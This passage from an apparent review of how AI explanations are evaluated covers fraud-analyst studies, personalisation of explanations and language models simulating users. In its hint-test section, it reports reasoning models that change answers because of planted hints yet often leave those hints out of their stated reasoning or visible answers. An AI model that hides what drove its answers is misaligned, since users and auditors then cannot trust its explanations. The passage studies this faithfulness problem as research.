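| Conditional | Similar real cases | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Altered cases with a different output | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Real cases with a chosen output | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the conditional version, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, that interval would correspond to being right 67% to 81% of the time with them.

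The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst rating for clarity. Participants probably rated it poorly because zero is often not a sensible value for a feature. For example, the attribution for a 40-year-old's age compares her with a newborn. The zero baseline's lead on deletion is less certain, because scores varied widely between datasets and a method scores better when its reference matches the metric's. The confusion participants reported also slowed them down, as they took about 16% longer over a typical case with the zero baseline than with no explanation.

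Joint-marginal values were the clearest, although of the three versions that draw on the data without looking at the output, they are computed from the least realistic cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that an explanation of the model alone may be easier to follow than one that also reflects how features go together.

They also compared computed metrics with ratings across individual cases and found that none of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence, which agrees with most of the comparisons on images and counterfactuals. They report that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Their sparsity score is lower for sparser explanations, so the finding would be the opposite if they did not reverse the score. But the averages by version fit their reading, since the conditional version had the least sparse explanations and raised confidence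 most.

### Confidence without accuracy

Three versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about half but did not detectably improve accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The finding is a good reason to worry about overreliance, because an analyst who feels sure has less reason to check the data or ask a colleague.

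Accuracy doesn't measure overreliance. Suppose the model is wrong in 25 of 100 cases. The table shows three groups of people with the same accuracy.

| | Wrong outputs accepted (of 25) | Right outputs rejected (of 75) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Explanation A | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Explanation B | 10 | 15 | 75 |

An explanation could make people more confident whether it increases overreliance or reduces it. If it reduces overreliance, people might be more confident because they think they have caught the model's mistakes. Higher confidence could even be an improvement if people had been less sure than their results justified. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often people accept wrong outputs with and without explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have published their case reviews, so other researchers may be able to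 calculate these rates.

The two versions that raised people's confidence most were also the least accurately computed, and often put the wrong feature first. A neural network estimated the Shapley values for every version, to keep the comparison fair and fast. Its top feature matched the one from a much longer calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to their definitions rather than to estimation error, but this is open to doubt for the conditional and counterfactual versions because their match rates were so much lower.

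### Who took part, and for how long

Only five of the 37 participants were professionals, so the study can't show whether explanations affect professionals differently. Many of the others knew machine learning well, but few knew the subject of their dataset. All three fraud studies used tabular data, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results may differ for images or text.

The studies are also not independent of each other. Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, employs five of the 2026 paper's seven authors, six of the 2021 paper's seven, and four of the 2024 paper's nine. It is unclear which result the company would prefer, but a team with other users and software might get different results.

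None of the experiments followed people long enough to see whether they learn to use explanations or to ignore them. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in their normal work they find out how their decisions turned out and improve as a result. They had no such feedback during the experiment, so they could not tell when an explanation had misled them.

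## Whether explanations should be personalised

Personalisation means giving different people different explanations according to their role, knowledge, traits, preferences or results. Most experiments described so far report one average for each explanation, so they can't show whether an explanation that does badly on average is best for some people.

### Measuring explanations for particular people

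Evaluators can account for individual differences by scoring an explanation against what the person wants from it. The refused applicant in the toy credit model may want to know how to get the loan next time, so a suitable test is whether she can name a change that would get her approved. An auditor who reads the same letter needs a different test.

Researchers can also give everyone the same test and report the results by group, such as novices and experts. This takes little extra work if enough people from each group take part.

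It is much harder to estimate which explanation suits which person. A lender might test a text explanation and a chart on equal numbers of novices and experts, and measure how often participants correctly predict the model's decision.

| | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 60% |
| Experts | 60% | 80% |

Accuracy averages 70% for both formats, text and charts, and for both groups, novices and experts. A study that compared only the average for each format or each group would therefore find no difference, even though giving text to the novices and charts to the experts would raise accuracy to 80%.

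The gain from matching depends on an interaction between format and trait, which means that the effect of the format differs between groups:

interaction = (text − chart, for novices) − (text − chart, for experts) = 20 − (−20) = 40 points

Matching explanations to users helps only if the best format differs between groups. An interaction between format and group is necessary for this, but not sufficient. Suppose experts score 85% with text and 83% with charts, while novices score 20 points higher with text than with charts. The interaction is 18 points, but both groups should get text.

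Interactions are also difficult to estimate. An interaction is a difference between differences, and with four equal groups its standard error is twice that of the overall difference between text and charts. A study therefore needs four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the overall difference.

Even a real interaction may bring little practical benefit. If 90% of the lender's readers are novices, sending everyone the text gives 78% accuracy, and perfect matching raises that only to 80%. If the lender puts one person in ten in the wrong group, accuracy falls back to 78%.

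### Studies that compare people but not formats

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) examines whether personal characteristics predict how people respond to explanations. The researchers asked 149 people to spend 20 minutes checking comments that a model had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the screen showed the ten words that LIME rated most important. Participants then rated their trust and understanding and answered 12 questions about the system. The researchers compared these results, and how actively people used the system, with age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits.

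Only age and openness (curiosity and receptiveness to new ideas) predicted demonstrated understanding. Someone 30 years older scored about 1.7 points lower out of 15, and each extra point on the seven-point openness scale went with a score about half a point lower. Age and personality together accounted for about 11% of the variance in scores. Perceived and demonstrated understanding were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

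The openness result may be a fluke. Nimmo and colleagues used a short questionnaire that measures openness less reliably than longer ones. They also tested eight characteristics against four outcomes, so we would expect one or two significant results by chance. The age result is stronger statistically, but some of the test questions were about using the software, such as how to adjust a word's weight. Since nobody used the software without explanations, older participants may just have found it harder to use.

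Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question whether researchers should pursue personalisation based on such detailed characteristics. But everyone in the study saw the same format, so it couldn't test whether different formats suit different people. In the lender's example, novices would score 20 points higher than experts in a text-only study and 20 points lower in a chart-only one, but neither study would measure the benefit of matching formats to users. Using a single format can also hide a trait that matters. If both groups scored 70% with text, expertise would appear irrelevant in a text-only study, even if charts raised experts' scores to 90%.

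The age result is still useful, because if older people understand a display less well, a designer has a reason to improve it, perhaps for everyone. But the result doesn't show that older people need a different kind of explanation.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some saw only its output, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. The researchers split participants at the median score on a six-item scale of need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

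The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or reported mental effort. Average accuracy was about 52%, and the estimate makes an overall difference of more than about six points unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that need for cognition had little overall effect on accuracy in this task. The reported tests compared the groups overall and did not check which format suited which group, so the result is not evidence against matching. The novices and experts in the lender's example also have equal overall accuracy.

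Cau and Spano also criticise the common practice of dividing people at the median, which they used themselves. This split can produce groups of unequal size and makes results harder to reproduce. The dividing line depends on who took part, and people just above it differ little from those just below.

### Explanations that students did not open

Some evidence from tutoring software suggests that a user's traits can change the effect of explanations. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) studied a program that teaches students an algorithm for problems in which many choices must fit together. When the program predicts from a student's actions that they are learning little, it gives them a hint about using its tools. Some students could also open an explanation of why they had received the hint. Access to the explanations increased students' trust in the hints and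 made the hints seem more useful.

The effect of explanations on learning depended on students' conscientiousness, a trait that includes self-discipline and dedication to goals. According to the summary in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations than without, while highly conscientious students learned less with them. Students low in need for cognition engaged less with the explanations.

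This is the kind of interaction that would justify matching explanations to users, because the best option differed between groups. But the study compared having explanations with having none, rather than comparing two formats. The evidence is also weak, because only 17 students used the version without explanations. An even split by conscientiousness would leave eight or nine of them in each group.

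Bahel and colleagues then designed a version for students low in both traits, who seemed likely to benefit from explanations but unlikely to open them. The first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a message pointed out its value and asked whether they were sure. The comparison group had to click a button to see the same explanations.

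| | Opened automatically | Opened on request |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 16 |
| Students who read beyond the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The learning gain is the improvement from a test before the session to one after it, as a share of the largest possible improvement. A student who went from 50% to 85% would have a gain of 0.7. The tests covered the algorithm the students were learning, not how the program chose its hints.

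The difference in learning is statistically significant but suspiciously large. At 2.9 standard deviations, it is more than twice what Bahel and colleagues count as a very large effect, so the two groups would hardly overlap. Opening a window automatically would probably make less difference in a larger study.

It is also unclear whether students learned more because they read more. Time spent on explanations had a correlation of 0.5 with learning across the two groups combined. But one group read more and learned more on average, so a correlation could appear even if reading made no difference within either group. Two students in the comparison group read far more than anyone else there and learned very little.

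Students tended to rate the explanations as less useful, more confusing and more distracting when they opened automatically, although none of these differences was significant. The comparison is also unfair to the automatic version, because in the other group only the seven students who had chosen to open an explanation rated it, which left out those who saw no need for one. Students with automatic explanations reported a better general understanding of the hints. They also learned more, so a designer who relied only on ratings of the explanations might have kept the less effective version.

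All the students were low in both traits, so the study can't show that matching caused the gain; automatic explanations might help everyone. Nine students in the comparison group never opened an explanation, and three of them said they had not noticed the button. To test matching, researchers would also have to recruit students high in both traits and give each version to some students of each type. The earlier results suggest that highly conscientious students might do worse with automatic explanations, but too few students took part for us to be confident of this.

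Need for cognition may mainly affect who looks at explanations. Conati and colleagues describe two studies of music recommendations by Martijn Millecamp and others. When people had to open the explanations themselves, the effect of explanations on their confidence depended on their need for cognition. The researchers did not find this in a follow-up study in which the explanations were always visible. If the results differed because need for cognition affects who opens explanations, designers could make explanations easier to see without testing anyone's personality.

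### When people prefer one explanation and do better with another

A system can also personalise by giving people more of the explanations they say they like. This is risky if those explanations don't help them. Conati and colleagues mention a study of conference recommendations in which the type of explanation people preferred was not always the most effective. In another study, people were more satisfied with explanations that mentioned only the attributes they cared about, but no more satisfied with the items recommended.

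*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing explanations. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could recognise these because the explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio.

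In a first experiment, 30 people used all three formats, and most liked sentences best. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted images, and they were least likely to make several mistakes in a row with decision trees. The researchers also grouped people by their favourite format and found no significant differences in which format they performed best with, but the groups that preferred images or decision trees were probably too small for a reliable test.

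The second experiment introduced a method that balances preference and performance. It keeps two sets of probabilities for each person. One favours formats that the person has said they would like to see again, and the other favours formats with which they have made fewer mistakes. The program combines them as follows:

chance of a format = λ × (its chance based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (its chance based on performance)

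Here λ is the program's estimate of how likely the person is to choose the right direction. Suppose someone likes highlighted images but makes fewer mistakes with sentences, so that the probability of showing an image would be 0.6 based on preference alone and 0.2 based on performance alone. The program then shows an image 56% of the time at an easy junction, where λ = 0.9, and 24% of the time at a difficult one, where λ = 0.1.

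The 60 participants each used the balanced method and one alternative.

| Balanced method compared with | People | Wrong suggestions accepted | Extra steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formats | 12 | Fewer (p = 0.03) | No significant difference |
| Preference only | 12 | Fewer (p = 0.02) | Fewer (p = 0.04) |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
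| Sentences for everyone | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People gave more positive feedback during the task when the program followed only their preferences, even though they made more mistakes. When they later described how well each method accommodated their preferences, the preference-only method had no significant advantage. The results suggest people's feedback on individual explanations is a poor basis for choosing what to show them.

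Gains over random selection are weaker evidence for personalisation, because random selection is easy to beat if one format is best for everybody. Suppose everyone scores 80% with sentences and 60% with images. Random selection gives an average of 70%. A program that learns from people's mistakes will move everyone towards sentences and raise the average score to nearly 80%, even though there are no individual differences to adapt to. The fairest comparison is with the best single format for everyone, and the balanced method had no detectable advantage over sentences.

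Silva and colleagues take this last result to mean that the balanced method will not do worse than the best format, so designers could use it without first finding out which format is best. But a comparison with 12 people can't establish that. The other results are also fragile, because the researchers made 20 comparisons and the five significant ones had p values between 0.02 and 0.04.

The method also requires a way to identify people's mistakes. The best route was known in the simulator, but a lender can't tell which of its refusals were mistakes, so a program for loan officers might have to learn from practice cases with known outcomes.

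### Adapting to expertise and role

Recent systems often adapt to what people know or what job they do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested this with an assistant that answers questions about business software. These answers are not explanations of a model's output, but pitching them at the right level is a similar problem. The personalised assistant gave novices more detail, step-by-step instructions and less jargon, and gave experts short technical answers. Each person answered eight exam questions with the ordinary assistant and eight with the personalised one, and had ten minutes for each set.

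| Level of expertise | People | Score with ordinary assistant (%) | Score with personalised assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| Expert | 4 | 68.3 | 74.2 |

These differences are too small to interpret with so few people. Four people answered at most 32 questions with each assistant, so the fall among intermediates amounts to fewer than two answers. Li and colleagues, who present the study as a pilot, suggest that the longer answers did not always help non-experts under time pressure, even if the same people would have liked them at other times. If so, the best answer depends on the task as well as the person.

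Even a larger version of this study would not isolate the effect of matching, because the personalised assistant may have given better answers in general. Researchers could check this by giving some novices the answers meant for experts, and some experts those meant for novices. If people did just as well with mismatched answers, matching would not explain the benefit. Mismatched explanations would be a useful control for the same reason as placebic ones.

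*Explaining AI Without Code* assigned ten novices and ten experts to see three kinds of explanation either one after another or all together. This design could detect whether the effect of presentation depends on expertise, but only if the interaction were very large, because each combination of expertise and presentation had only five people.

Language models make it much easier to write several versions of an explanation. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, 2025) describes a system that has different explanations for machine learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to explain plans for teams of robots and people, such as which robot should do the plumbing on a building site. It chooses the level of detail, tone and layout based on the reader's role, the explanations similar readers have accepted, and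 a prediction of how attentive the reader is. A language model then writes the explanation.

Readers correctly identified the intended audience for 49.8% of the building-site explanations, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among the three audiences. In a separate survey of 32 people, 12 of the 19 who received an explanation meant to be highly detailed described it as a summary. A system can therefore choose the right level of detail for someone and still fail to provide it.

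The same 32 people then chose the detail, tone and layout they wanted and received a second explanation. Ratings tended to rise among the 13 non-experts and 15 AI experts, and to fall among the four finance and management experts. People chose the settings themselves, so the study doesn't test whether the system can infer what they need. Nobody received a second explanation that ignored their choices, so some of the higher ratings may have come from seeing the plan explained twice.

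*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses readers' feedback to adapt explanations written by a language model. The system checks each draft and revises it where necessary. In tests on healthcare and finance, this made explanations more complete and closer to the requested style than unchecked drafts. Checking is particularly important when every reader gets a different text, because nobody can review one standard version in advance. But a text can match the requested style without helping the reader understand the model.

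### Which differences are worth adapting to

A person's role is usually a better reason to adapt an explanation than their personality, because people in different roles often have different questions. A loan applicant and an auditor, for example, need different answers, whatever the tone or layout. The lender also knows each person's role without having to test them. Nimmo and colleagues recommend studying such broad groups before finer differences between individuals.

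There is some evidence that preferences differ by role. Bahel and colleagues describe a study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients and clinicians saw both a short and a detailed explanation. Patients preferred the short one and clinicians the detailed one. Because both groups saw both versions, this is evidence of an interaction between role and level of detail, although only for preferences.

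The situation can matter as well as the reader. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), 698 people each ranked six kinds of explanation for one of six decisions. Overall, people most often favoured a complete list of the reasons. For a refused loan, however, the most popular explanations were a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had got the loan. For a delayed journey, people liked a comparison with their usual trip about as much as the complete list. A lender already knows which applicants it has refused, so it could act on the loan result without knowing anything about their personalities.

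Personal characteristics had weaker effects. People with more education found the complete list more understandable, but most of the significant effects of traits and circumstances were around 0.1 standard deviations. All of these results are preferences about imagined decisions, not test results.

Prior knowledge is a plausible reason to adapt an explanation, since someone who doesn't know a technical term can't use a sentence that depends on it. But it is hard to find out what people know. Li and colleagues had a language model rate the expertise shown in users' questions from 0 (novice) through 1 (intermediate) to 2 (expert). Experts' questions averaged 0.53 and intermediates' 0.43. The difference was statistically significant across 1,198 questions, but the experts' average was still closer to the novice rating than to the expert rating. A system that relied on these ratings would often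 choose the wrong version of an explanation.

Asking people directly is more reliable for some purposes but takes up their time. Nimmo and colleagues doubt that people will fill in a long questionnaire unless they use a system repeatedly. A fraud analyst who reviews payments every day might fill one in, and the system could also learn from her results. An applicant who will get only one letter has little reason to answer questions about her personality beforehand.

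She may also have good reasons to refuse. A lender that measures her conscientiousness to write a better letter could later use the score to decide whether to lend to her. Bahel and colleagues hope to detect traits automatically from people's actions and eye movements, which would save time but make it harder for people to know what the system has inferred. Some participants in Ahn and Alikhani's study already objected to explanations that mentioned their age, gender or marital status, and a few raised concerns about profiling. One wrote that the "data they collect on me makes me distrust the system."

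Tailoring can also make an explanation more convincing without making it more useful. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs (2025)* compared generic and contextualised explanations of film recommendations in an experiment with 759 people, and its measures included persuasiveness and what people intended to do next. A persuasive explanation does little harm if it leads someone to watch a dull film, but if a bank tailored explanations to persuade each loan officer, the officers might accept more of the model's mistakes.

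Giving people a choice avoids most of the cost and the privacy problems. The refusal letter could start with the main reasons, then offer the full calculation, definitions of the terms and a list of possible changes. The applicant could then pick what answers her question without telling the lender anything about herself. She may still choose a format she likes but misreads, so the lender should test each part of the letter on people with different levels of knowledge. If one version works best for all of them, everybody should see it first.

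## Explanations written or rated by language models

A language model can write a clear explanation of a decision even without information about what caused it. Suppose the lender asks a language model to write the refused applicant's letter and gives it her file, but leaves out the attribution of 5, 3 and 1. It can still write a polite letter about her debt and her new job, because lenders often refuse people for such reasons. She may be satisfied with the letter, although nothing in it came from the credit model.

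Fluent text therefore further weakens the already weak link between ratings and fidelity. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps from explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, once alone and once with text a language model had written about them. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26.

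The study did not test anyone's understanding and had no placebic text for comparison. The prompt also required the language model to include any known improvements in accuracy. The text about a factory heatmap therefore included the finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could increase trust without explaining anything.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want explanations to put comprehension first. They propose systems that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of describing how the algorithm decided. A rejected loan applicant might prefer this kind of explanation, but a sensible reason for refusing her need not be the lender's actual reason. Meske and colleagues ask how such explanations can stay faithful.

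A reader can check a text that describes an attribution against the attribution's numbers, but a self-explanation, in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer, comes with no such numbers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026) call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, and cite studies in which people found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They also doubt that metrics based on removing features suit language models, which may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been deleted.

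### The hint test

One way to test a self-explanation is to plant a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these influenced the models' answers without appearing in the explanations. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
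2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose the lender has a language model decide 100 applications, then adds a note to each file saying that a manager expects the opposite decision and has the model decide again. The decision changes in 40 cases, and the explanation mentions the note in 10 of them, a rate of 25%. The other 60 cases don't count, because an explanation can reasonably leave out a note that made no difference.

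In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by kind of hint, with explanations acknowledging 53.9% of hints that appealed to an expert's opinion but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

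These rates cover the model's full reasoning, which a user may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for hint-related words. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
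| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate in the first study, the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 92.5% of cases. An auditor who can read the reasoning and an applicant who sees only the letter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

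### Problems with counting mentions

Researchers have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Searching for words is a rough method, because the list includes common words like "source" and "sequence", which could appear in long reasoning for other reasons. It can also miss a paraphrase. A third paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. On expert-opinion hints, some classifiers agreed hardly more than chance would predict. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from their using different classifiers.

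Answers can also change by chance, because language models can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose 8 of the lender's 40 decisions would have changed even without the note. If all ten mentions were among the other 32, the correct rate would be 31%, not 25%. Asking each question several times with and without the hint would help separate the hint's effect from chance.

An explanation that leaves out a hint the model used may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by drawing many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the share of questions with at least one faithful explanation rose steadily as more were drawn, reaching nearly 90% with 16 explanations for one small model. Drawing more made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares. This is good evidence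 that some omissions depend on what the model happens to include in a given explanation. The finding doesn't help the applicant much, since she gets only one letter.

More basically, the researcher knows what caused the answer only because she planted the hint. Models may also stop following hints as they improve. If the hint led a better model to change only two of the lender's 100 decisions, the rate would be based on only two explanations. Success on hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. When Hase and Potts trained models to give more faithful explanations, the improvement was 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

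In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for causes of model behaviour in real conversations rather than planting them. Their program finds an unexpected answer, edits the prompt, and samples new answers to see whether the behaviour changes. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 answers. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30. An explanation that attributed the mistake to the names would therefore have passed a direct check.

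### Predicting answers to related questions

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. It extends the counterfactual simulation test described earlier to explanations in ordinary language. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

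The hint test checks for one known cause, while this test checks whether the explanation as a whole is informative. An explanation could leave out the manager's note and still help a reader predict most of the lender's other decisions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the test to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features for most of the datasets. Five other language models, the predictors, saw the first case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues calculated the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

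normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the normalised gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained useful information about how the models decide.

Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

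It is less clear whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on data about the behaviour of one model in the pair, the other learned to predict that behaviour just as well as the model itself did. The tasks differed, so both results could be right.

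The predictors in these tests were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

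Two language models doing a similar task gained about 15 and 31 points on average. They were tested on more explanations than the people were. They could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, a lender that tested its letters only on language models might greatly overestimate how much the letters help applicants.

The benefit of an explanation can also depend on which language model reads it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak reader models but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

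### Language models in place of people

A language model can fill in a questionnaire thousands of times for little money, which makes it an attractive substitute for users. Researchers check the quality of its answers by comparing them with people's.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published studies and replaced the participants with 14 language models. For four, they correlated the models' ranking of the explanations with the ranking from the human results. For the fifth, about advice after a loan refusal, they measured whether the models were more willing to make smaller changes.

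| Study | What the models ranked or preferred | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Six explanations, by interest in seeing the film | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Three conditions, by test accuracy | 0.71 |
| Relying on AI advice | Three conditions, by decision accuracy | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | Three explanations, by the model's gain in accuracy | 0.57 |
| Advice after a loan refusal | Smaller changes over larger ones | 0.51 |

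Three of the correlations are each based on only three conditions, so they are less encouraging than they look. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and three of those orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order, so a model that ranked at random would reach 0.5 half the time. Eight of the 14 models matched the human order for teaching exactly, when we would expect two or three to do so by chance. This is better evidence, although models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

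The result for film recommendations is more informative because it covers six explanations, but the human study dates from 2000, so its findings may have been in the models' training data. The loan result doesn't directly measure agreement with people. In the original study, people's willingness to act was only moderately related to the size of the change, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 may resemble people less than one with 0.5.

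A language model that does well on one task can also fail on another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the human order exactly for teaching and for reliance on advice, but their orders for improving a model had a correlation of −0.5 with the human order. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such results alongside user studies, not in place of them.

Agreement between language models and people can be low for individual judgements. The language model that Hong and Roth compared with their participants made the same yes-or-no prediction as a person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate 30 people because it showed signs of bias and a lack of depth.

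Agreement also depends on the quality being rated. Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA-RF*, compared automatic scores with two experts' ratings of 120 charts and their accompanying text. Scores based on checks against the data, such as whether the values were correct, correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.68 to 0.74. Language models' ratings of insight and coherence had the lowest correlations, at 0.42 to 0.52. These texts explained data rather than a model's output, but the pattern is a problem for anyone hoping to replace users with language models. A program can already check whether a letter reports the right numbers, so the lender would want a language model mainly to rate qualities that can't be calculated, and the language models agreed least with the experts on those.

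### Why simulated users may be too alike

Kenny and colleagues explain how a language model can rank explanations correctly even if its ratings are wrong. Suppose applicants rate letter A at 5.0 on average and letter B at 4.4. A model that rates every letter one point too high gives them 6.0 and 5.4, and still ranks them correctly. But if it rates A one point too high and B 1.8 points too high, perhaps because B is longer, B gets 6.2 and ranks first. The ranking stays correct as long as the two errors differ by less than the real gap of 0.6.

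Large differences between explanations are therefore easier to reproduce than small ones, but a designer choosing between two similar drafts relies on the small ones. The errors may also differ more between the drafts when a language model wrote one of them, since Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that these models can favour their own text.

Reproducing differences between people is harder. The variance in people's ratings has two parts:

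total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages

Suppose half the applicants always rate a letter 2 and the other half always rate it 6. The average is 4, and all the variance is between people. A language model that always answers 4 matches the average but not any applicant's rating. If the lender increased the randomness of the model's output until its ratings were as spread out as the applicants', the spread would come from the sampling and wouldn't show who likes the letter or why. Running the model 1,000 times would give a precise estimate of the model's average rating without adding any people.

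Researchers often try to vary simulated participants by describing a person in the prompt, such as a novice or an expert. The simulated novice then gives the answers that the model associates with novices, which real novices may not share. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reviews some of the difficulties. Aher and colleagues reproduced classic experiments with simulated participants but found that the participants could be unrealistically accurate. A simulated novice who knows too much might find every letter easy to understand. Liu and colleagues showed that results based on such descriptions are fragile.

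When language models simulate users, accuracy for each group matters most for personalisation, which is useful only if the best explanation differs between groups. A simulation could produce such a difference from a stereotype, or miss a real one. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare each simulated group with real people from that group, because the overall averages could match even if the results for each group did not.

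### Who rated ProfileXAI's explanations

ProfileXAI produces separate explanations for machine learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users. The satisfaction scores published for these three groups came from a language model, not from members of the groups. Corrales had the model rate the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven items based on the questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, for 200 cases from each of two medical datasets.

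| Method behind the explanation | Heart disease | Thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| LIME | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The scores show that this language model, with these prompts, slightly preferred the SHAP-based explanations. A developer could use such ratings to find unclear or incomplete drafts before showing them to anyone. But these ratings can't show that patients or doctors were satisfied. In the original questionnaire, users judge whether an explanation is useful to their goals, but a simulated user has no diagnosis to make or treatment to choose.

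The differences between the groups are even harder to interpret. The paper describes domain experts as the most critical, with an average score of 3.77, but the simulated machine learning experts averaged only about 0.06 points more. On the heart disease data, the machine learning experts gave the lowest scores. Each group also had its own version of the text, so a difference could come from the text, the prompt's description of the reader, or both.

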